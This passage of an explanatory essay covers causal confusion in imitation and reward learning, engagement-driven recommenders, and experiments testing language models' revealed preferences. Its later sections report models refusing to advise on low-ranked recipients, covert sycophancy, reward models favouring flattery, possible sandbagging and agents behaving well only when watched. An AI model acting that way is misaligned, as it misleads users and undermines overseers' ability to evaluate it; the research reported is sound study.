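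Trying out the sets revealed the true causes in the hill and hopping tasks within tens of attempts. Asking the demonstrator also revealed them, and took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method of asking an expert about the situations a learner gets into. DAgger needed hundreds of questions to reach similar scores in the hill task and tens of thousands in the hopping task. In the Atari games, only the trials helped. The remedy works less well if each input mixes several factors, as the pixels of a picture do, so the researchers first had to use another network to separate the factors.

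The remedy is of limited use for learning values. Trials require someone to score the results, which is difficult if nobody yet knows what the person cares about. Questions show what she responds to, but not why. Six o'clock does cause the owner to turn up her heating, so a thermostat that identified every cause correctly would still treat her old routine the same way as her concern for her father.

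### When the demonstrator sees more than the learner

The learner may also lack an input that the demonstrator uses. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a program that learns to drive from drone recordings of a highway. The drone records the cars' speeds and positions but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches.

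In the simplest version, speed and light each take one of two values, and the driver should accelerate exactly when the two match. She always gets this right. But in the recordings she accelerates half the time at either speed, so a program that copies those frequencies perfectly accelerates at random and is right only half the time.

Zhang and colleagues prove when a causal diagram guarantees that an imitator can do as well as the demonstrator, even if nobody has recorded how well she did. The check has two steps:

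1. Delete the arrows that lead out of the action.
2. Look for a set of factors that the learner can observe, and that the action doesn't affect, which blocks every remaining path between the action and the result.

A path can follow arrows in either direction. Taking a factor into account usually blocks the paths through it, but if two of a path's arrows point into the factor, the path is already blocked and taking the factor into account opens it. If a suitable set of factors exists, the learner should copy how often the demonstrator takes each action given those factors. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, although the learner can sometimes use the recorded probabilities to find another way to match her.

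In the highway diagram, the speeds and the tail light each have an arrow to the driver's action and another to the result. Only the light could block the path from the action back to the light and on to the result. The learner can't see the light, so the path stays open and imitation fails.

Imitation can succeed if the hidden factor affects the result only through the demonstrator's actions. Suppose a driver goes faster when her radio plays a fast song, and the music affects the journey only through her driving. Any other factor that influences both her driving and the journey does so through the speeds and positions, which the learner can see. The program will speed up at random instead of with the music, but on average it will do as well as she does.

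An extra input can also make imitation worse. In a simulation, Zhang and colleagues added a car on the left whose braking depended on the hidden tail light and on the weather, which also affected the result. A program that ignored this car matched the driver's results almost exactly, differing by 0.002, while one that used it differed by 0.29. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the check to several actions in a row.

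The learner needs the diagram to run the check, and the recordings don't include it. Even then, passing the check guarantees only that the learner will match the demonstrator's results, including any caused by her mistakes.

Hidden causes still limit current driving programs. Researchers often train them in a simulator to copy an expert program that is given the position of everything, including pedestrians behind parked vans. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) restricted such an expert to what the learner's sensors could detect. They also made it more cautious where the learner would be uncertain, for instance at night. On one set of long routes, the learner's driving score, which combines distance completed with penalties for violations, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 with the same model and amount of data. The expert scored no better than before. On a set of short routes, the learner's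 score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing hidden causes.

### What more data doesn't fix

More demonstrations help only if they separate the true cause from whatever usually accompanies it. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three robot-control models trained on a collection of over a million recorded episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. The collection combines recordings from many laboratories, each with its own tasks, backgrounds and camera angles, so a model can often infer the task from the image without using the instruction.

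Xing and colleagues reproduced the problem with a real robot arm and two cameras. In training, each camera angle always came with the same instruction. When they swapped the pairings, the robot succeeded 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles, raised this to 75%. In a simulation, they made the training data more varied by increasing the number of camera angles from two to ten. Each task had its own angle, so the angle still revealed the task, and success on new pairings fell to zero.

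Larger or generally more capable models aren't necessarily safer. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same two tasks, each shown from a different camera angle. Several larger models followed the camera angle instead of the instruction, while one of the smallest never did. The model built on the component with the best general test scores often took this shortcut. A training method that made it harder to identify the task from the picture reduced the problem and often removed it.

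The brake-light error also persists in newer forms. According to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), driving programs can get competitive scores using only the car's own motion and navigation directions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes the error to designs that give the planning component direct access to the car's motion.

*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) concerns a robot that already has a basic controller and learns corrections from a human operator. Each correction is the operator's action minus the controller's action. The controller's action is also one of the learner's inputs, so the learner can reproduce that part of the correction exactly by copying it, and no amount of data can prevent this.

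Some researchers attribute these errors to feedback rather than causal confusion. In feedback, a learner's actions lead it into situations unlike the demonstrations. The two explanations overlap, because the brake light misleads a program only once the program's own braking controls the light.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

A system that learned what the thermostat's owner wants, and not just what she does, could heat her father's new bedroom without further demonstrations. One way to learn this is to show people pairs of behaviours, ask which is better, and fit a reward function to their answers using the softmax rule. A second program then looks for behaviour that maximises that reward.

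Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this on three simulated robot tasks. They used the known true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons for each task. The table compares robots trained on the learned reward with robots trained on the true one.

| Task | New comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
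| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reach a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The failing robots scored higher on the learned reward than the successful ones, so the second program wasn't at fault. In the reaching task, good behaviour in the training data was correlated with slightly faster movement, so the robot folded its arm and spun. In the feeding task, the spoon approached the patient from the front in nearly all the examples, so the spoon's position minus the mouth's position got smaller as the spoon got closer. The learned reward favoured small values of this difference. But the difference becomes negative and keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head.

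Hidden causes can also lead a system to learn the wrong values. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4% when it couldn't, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward still succeeded 99% of the time, so the missing information had damaged only the inference about what people wanted.

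Inferring a reward can be riskier than imitation because the program then searches for whatever scores highest, including behaviour that nobody compared. Suppose the owner compares bedroom temperatures between 15 and 21 degrees and always prefers the warmer one. A reward that rises with temperature fits all her answers. A thermostat that copied her would stay at 21 degrees, but one that maximised this reward would make the room as hot as the boiler allowed. This adds to the problems that many reward functions fit the same choices and that a wrong model of human error distorts the inferred reward. Tien and colleagues tried penalising behaviour unlike the training data, but the robots exploited the penalty too and did even worse. They were more hopeful about collecting new comparisons as the robot's behaviour changes. In the example, this would let the owner say that 35 degrees is too hot.

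Companies train language models using reward models, which learn from comparisons of answers and still make similar errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined superficial features of answers, such as length and style. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with the preferences of the trained reward models but at −0.12 with people's preferences, and the study traced the bias to the training data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that even state-of-the-art reward models favour agreement with the user and the writing styles of particular language models.

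Removing one bias can strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers stop a reward model from favouring long answers, training can shift towards features correlated with length, such as flattery and a confident tone. Longer answers are also sometimes better. In one study the paper cites, two methods of removing the bias more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

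### What clicks record

Recommender systems learn from people on a far larger scale. They choose what to show by predicting what users will click on or watch, and a click can come from impulse or habit as well as from considered preference. Kleinberg and colleagues, who described the party guest and the bowl of chips, use a model to show how such clicks can mislead even a platform run only to benefit its users.

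They divide the user into an impulsive self and a considered self. After each item, the considered self is still interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to see another, whatever the considered self wants. They call p moreishness. While she is interested, an item is worth v to her on average, and each item costs her W, the value of what she could be doing instead. If she visits at all,

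expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the time when she wants to be there. The second covers the time after she has had enough but keeps scrolling. The considered self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The table gives an example with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
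| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.89 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| More moreish still | 0.80 | 0.85 | Doesn't visit | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits would see the same improvement in the second and third rows, from five items to nine, even though the user is much better off in one case and has lost most of the benefit in the other. If the platform keeps making its content more moreish, visits get longer until she suddenly gives up the site. Moreish content may also be more enjoyable, and a small increase in p can then leave her better off.

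The model rests on the normative assumption that only the considered self's preferences are the user's own. It also leaves out habit in the narrow sense. If a user opens the app whenever she waits for a bus, without deciding to, even her return visits are poor evidence that she benefits.

Several studies have tested the model's main implication, that engagement can diverge from what users say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards their political opponents. Users didn't prefer the political posts it selected, and said they felt worse about their opponents after reading the hostile ones. These results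 fit the two-self model, but they don't show that impulse caused the extra engagement, since people may also reply to a post because they think someone should object to it.

Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with. Other studies suggest that how a platform asks matters. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people interviewed about what they wanted preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. People who set up a feed by hand had no clear preference, at 33% to 28%. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young American adults, recommends using stated preferences alongside engagement data, not in place of it. That seems sensible, because someone who asks for more science news may be describing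 the reader she would like to be. If she then skips every science article, the platform has a reason to ask her again.

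## Applying the tests to AI models

An AI model can also do the right thing for several reasons. Suppose users ask a language model whether to give money to a children's hospital or an opera house, and it recommends the hospital in 20 conversations out of 20. It may have a stable preference for helping children. The company that runs the app may have told it to recommend the hospital, in instructions users don't see. Its training may have included many similar questions with similar answers, so that the familiar wording triggers the recommendation. Or it may falsely believe the opera house has closed.

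The tests for people carry over to AI models with small changes. An experimenter can remove the instruction, tell the model that the opera house is open, or ask the question in unfamiliar words. The experimenter can test outcome devaluation with one sentence telling the model that the hospital already has more money than it can spend. If the model still recommends the hospital, its answer doesn't depend on the good the money would do.

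Some of these tests are easier to run on a model than on a person. A model usually starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so an experimenter can repeat a question exactly, or change a single word, without worrying that the earlier test has changed the subject, as the fine in Haifa may have changed the parents.

Details that shouldn't matter can change a model's choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to choose between pairs of questions. Six of the models favoured one position on the page so strongly that they would pick the question there at least about 76% of the time when both questions were equally attractive. Experimenters can correct for this by randomising the order, but it is harder to deal with models that recognise a test. Wang and colleagues think this matters less for their own experiments, because there was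 no obvious right answer. That defence is weaker for moral choices, because a model can often guess which answer its developers would approve of.

### Good advice and hard work

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute studied whether models act on the preferences they state. They gave five leading models every pair from a list of 72 possible donation recipients, 2,556 pairs in all, and asked which of the two they preferred. They also had each model rank 36 of the recipients in a single answer. The two methods gave very similar rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92.

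In separate conversations, the models advised a user which recipient to support. Their advice closely matched their stated preferences, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. All five models also refused to advise more often when they ranked the recipients low. Nobody had told them to act on their preferences. When three of the models refused to advise on their favourite recipients, they explained 96–99% of the time that the choice was a personal decision, compared with 51–61% for their least favourite.

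These preferences are therefore stable across conversations. But asking a model which recipient it prefers is much like asking which one a user should support, and the same learned associations could produce both answers. The request for advice also described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

A harder test is whether a model does better work for a recipient it prefers. Slama and colleagues gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and told them that correct answers would help a user win money for a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate for recipients they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred.

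Slama and colleagues found no effect in any model on agentic tasks, which take several steps and require tools such as web search. However, they used only 69 such tasks and ten recipients per model, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than one percentage point. They also didn't directly measure sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) checked that their test could detect a change in effort. They first had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and fitted a ranking for each model that predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. In the main comparison, the researchers promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the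 entry won. Other models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promise.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first entry won |
| --- | --- |
| The sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51% |
| A strong plea for effort, or no plea | 77% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", or "a skilled essayist" (or translator, and so on) | 61% |
| The sponsor funds something harmful, or the prompt mentions no sponsor | 41% |

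The plea reliably improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the judges could recognise better work. A preferred outcome didn't reliably improve the work in any of the combinations. Replacing "skilled" with "world-class" had a larger effect than changing what the sponsor would fund. The harmful causes made the work worse, but training against harmful requests might explain that even if the models had no wish to prevent the harm.

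The models may also not have believed the promise. A model that thinks the sponsor is fictional has no reason to work harder for it, whatever it prefers. One participant in *do llms have desires*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is hard to write a realistic prompt in which lives depend on an essay. Models might also show effort in ways other than the quality of their work. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that when an agentic task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive it.

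### Asking for the model's probabilities

Unknown beliefs pose the same problem here as with the proposers in the ultimatum game, and the remedy is similar. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models decided whether a patient had a disease. They could answer yes, answer no or defer. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked each model for the probability that the patient had the disease.

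A model may answer yes because it assigns the disease a high probability, or because it assigns a low probability but weighs a missed case much more heavily than a false alarm. Ignoring the option to defer, a model that reports a probability of 25% should answer yes only if it counts a missed case as at least three times as bad as a false alarm, since 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 × 1. Yamin and colleagues used many such decisions, modelled with softmax noise, to estimate how each model weighed missed cases, false alarms and deferrals.

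They then calculated the best decision for each patient, given the model's probability and its estimated costs, and counted how often the model had made that decision. They did the same with the costs the models reported when asked. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included the probability the model had given earlier.

| Model | Matches its reported costs | Matches the costs inferred from its decisions | Matches inferred costs when reminded of its probability |
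| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' descriptions of their own priorities were therefore poor guides to their decisions. The inferred costs matched the decisions much better in three of the four models, but a high score doesn't always indicate a well-defined goal. A model that always deferred would get a perfect score with a deferral cost of zero, and some models deferred almost every time in some of the medical problems.

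The results hardly changed when the researchers added random noise to the reported probabilities or averaged five reports. Those checks would not reveal a model that consistently acts on a higher probability than it reports. If a model reports 25% but acts on 50%, answering yes does not imply that it considers a missed case worse than a false alarm.

When Yamin and colleagues corrected models' beliefs by giving them the true probability, the models also behaved as if deferring had become worse relative to making a mistake. This violates the exclusion restriction, which requires that information affect decisions only through beliefs. When the researchers assumed that the models still weighed deferring against mistakes as before, the correlation between the predicted and actual benefit of the information was −0.26. It rose to 0.75 when they allowed this weighting to change, although they had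 estimated the new weighting from the same decisions they were predicting.

Telling a model which costs to use usually moved its decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far. Sometimes it moved them in the wrong direction.

### Fitting preferences and errors together

A model can also make systematic mistakes that look like preferences. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimates preferences and mistakes together from three games. In each game, a language model and a scripted partner repeatedly choose a number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a common fund. The choices affect both players' earnings and an environmental score. The prompt states the partner's rule, so the model doesn't have to guess what the partner will do.

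The preferences consist of weights on the model's own earnings, the partner's earnings, the gap between them and the environment. The probability of choosing the number a is

P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) × P_far(a) + ω × P_near(a)] + ε/11

ε is how often the model chooses completely at random among the 11 numbers, and ω is how often it chooses based only on the current round. P_far is the softmax probability of a choice when the model plans ahead, and P_near is the softmax probability when it uses only the current round. Both include a bonus, b, for repeating the previous choice, and P_far can also discount later rounds.

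The bonus, b, separates repetition from preference. If a model valued all 11 numbers equally and b were 3, it would still repeat its last choice 67% of the time (e³/(e³ + 10)). An observer who left out b could mistake this repetition for a strong preference for contributing, say, four tokens.

Abels and colleagues found that fitting preferences and errors together predicted choices left out of the fitting better than simpler versions did, including one that assumed optimal planning. Estimates from one game also helped predict choices in the other two. This is better evidence of shared priorities than a good fit in one game, though shared errors could also improve the predictions. But preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tests, ten established and five designed for the study, didn't consistently predict behaviour in the games.

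Much of the variation arose because the researchers told the models to play 24 different characters, such as one who cares mainly about the environment. The inferred weights broadly matched these characters, which shows that the method can detect priorities a model has been told to adopt. This is useful for checking whether an agent represents its user. The match is weaker evidence of what the same model would do without the instruction. The relevant data for that question come from a control condition in which the models had no character to play.

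### The user's preferences or the model's own

When an AI agent chooses on someone's behalf, its choices may reflect her preferences, its own or both. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, assumes that it follows her preferences with probability α and its own the rest of the time, using a softmax rule in each case:

agent's choices = α × (user's choices) + (1 − α) × (choices from its own preferences)

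Suleymanov calls α "compliance" and the similarity between the user's and the agent's preferences "alignment". In a version of his numerical example adapted to lunches, the user's preferences for curry, soup and salad are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, the agent's are 1 : 2 : 3, and α is ½.

| Menu | User would choose | Agent's own preferences would choose | Agent is seen to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
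| Curry, soup, salad | 50%, 33%, 17% | 17%, 33%, 50% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Curry, soup | 60%, 40% | 33%, 67% | 47%, 53% |

Under a single softmax rule, taking salad off the menu would leave the ratio of curry to soup unchanged. Here it changes from 1 : 1 to 7 : 8, because the agent's own preferences had often led it to salad and now lead it mostly to soup. The change shows that the agent is mixing the user's preferences with its own. An analyst who also knows the user's choice probabilities can find α, because subtracting α times those probabilities from the agent's must leave the same ratio of curry to soup on both menus. Only α = ½ does this, and it leaves a ratio of 1 : 2, which is the agent's own preference.

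If the agent always chooses as the user would, the analyst can't tell full compliance from full alignment. The difference matters if the agent later becomes less compliant, because an agent that shares the user's tastes will still choose well, while one that was only deferring to the user may choose something the user hates.

If the analyst can't observe the user's own choices, they can usually still recover both the user's and the agent's preferences from menus drawn from at least four dishes, but they can't tell which are which. An agent that follows the user 90% of the time produces the same data as one that follows her 10% of the time if the user's and agent's preferences are swapped. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory and in ordinary use to detect an agent that behaves well only when someone is watching, but the analyst can't make that comparison without knowing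 which preferences are the user's.

The second set of preferences may not belong to the agent either, since the choices could look the same if the canteen had secretly instructed it to promote salad. The softmax rule can also fail for someone with only one set of preferences. For example, adding a second, nearly identical curry may take customers from the first curry and none from the soup. The laboratory version partly guards against this, because every informative pair of menus should give the same α, and an analyst can reject the model if they don't.

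### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most studies ask models about outcomes that never happen. Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models begin the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a shorter version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. For the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and the difference was larger in more capable models.

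This comparison rules out a simple dislike of long answers, but the model's beliefs about errors could still explain the result. It may expect to make mistakes when sorting 160 words, whereas a metaphor can't be wrong in the same way. An experimenter could test this by giving the model a reliable sorting tool, or by asking how many mistakes it expects and comparing tasks with equal expected accuracy.

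In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome, which Wang and colleagues call covert sycophancy. Nearly every model most preferred questions designed to produce the reflective essays that models write when they can write anything. The researchers call this a preference for leisure. But the models also preferred well-written questions, and another program had written the leisure questions, while the alternatives came from users of the website Quora. Rewriting the Quora questions in the program's style would show how much of the preference is for the subject.

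Wang and colleagues also cite evidence that a model's stated values can differ from its actions. Shen, Clark and Mitra found a substantial gap between the two, and Huang and colleagues found that models agree closely on the values they state but often behave differently. Making a model do the task it chooses narrows this gap but doesn't guarantee that the choice reveals a motive, because having to do the task matters to the model only if it already cares which task it does.

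### Whether a model has preferences at all

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) distinguishes two ways to understand an AI's preferences. In the literal sense, they are the rewards the AI pursues, which emerge from training and may be unknown even to its developers. In the other sense, "preference" is a convenient summary of coherent choices, and a model whose choices are stable enough can be described as if it were maximising something.

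Wang and colleagues say they use the word "preference" descriptively and take no position on whether models have experiences. But they conclude that models have private preferences "in roughly the same manner as individual humans". Their main reason is that developers had no obvious motive to train models to avoid tedious work or real-estate tasks, but training could also have produced a habit that developers didn't intend. They also found that more capable models chose between questions more consistently. However, they didn't compare the models with versions from before the final stages of training, so they can't say which stage produced a preference.

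Consistency doesn't settle the dispute, because both readings predict it. Language models also aren't fully consistent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reports that people can extract money from them through combinations of bets that are certain to lose, or through a series of trades that leaves the model worse off. People make inconsistent choices too, so this is evidence against perfectly coherent preferences, but not against having preferences.

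A model may also have learned to reproduce human preferences without having them. The life stories that Abdel Haq and colleagues showed to GPT-5.4 differed in features such as income, longevity and working conditions. A language model has no salary or lifespan like a human's, so its choices between the stories are better evidence of what it has learned about people than of what it wants.

The literal reading is more plausible if the same preference guides several kinds of behaviour. So far, models' preferences about donations predict their advice and refusals well, but have little or no measured effect on the quality of their work. Slama and colleagues offer two explanations. Training models to be helpful may suppress the effect of their preferences, in which case the preferences could still matter in ambiguous situations or in models with less of that training. Or the preferences may be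 shallow associations that affect little beyond the choices themselves. Comparing versions of one model with different amounts of helpfulness training would help to distinguish these explanations.

An experimenter could also give a model two ways to help the same recipient, such as advising a user or completing a task for a sponsor, and then make one useless. A model that cares about the recipient should put more effort into the one that still works, while a model that has only learned to recommend the recipient should behave as before.
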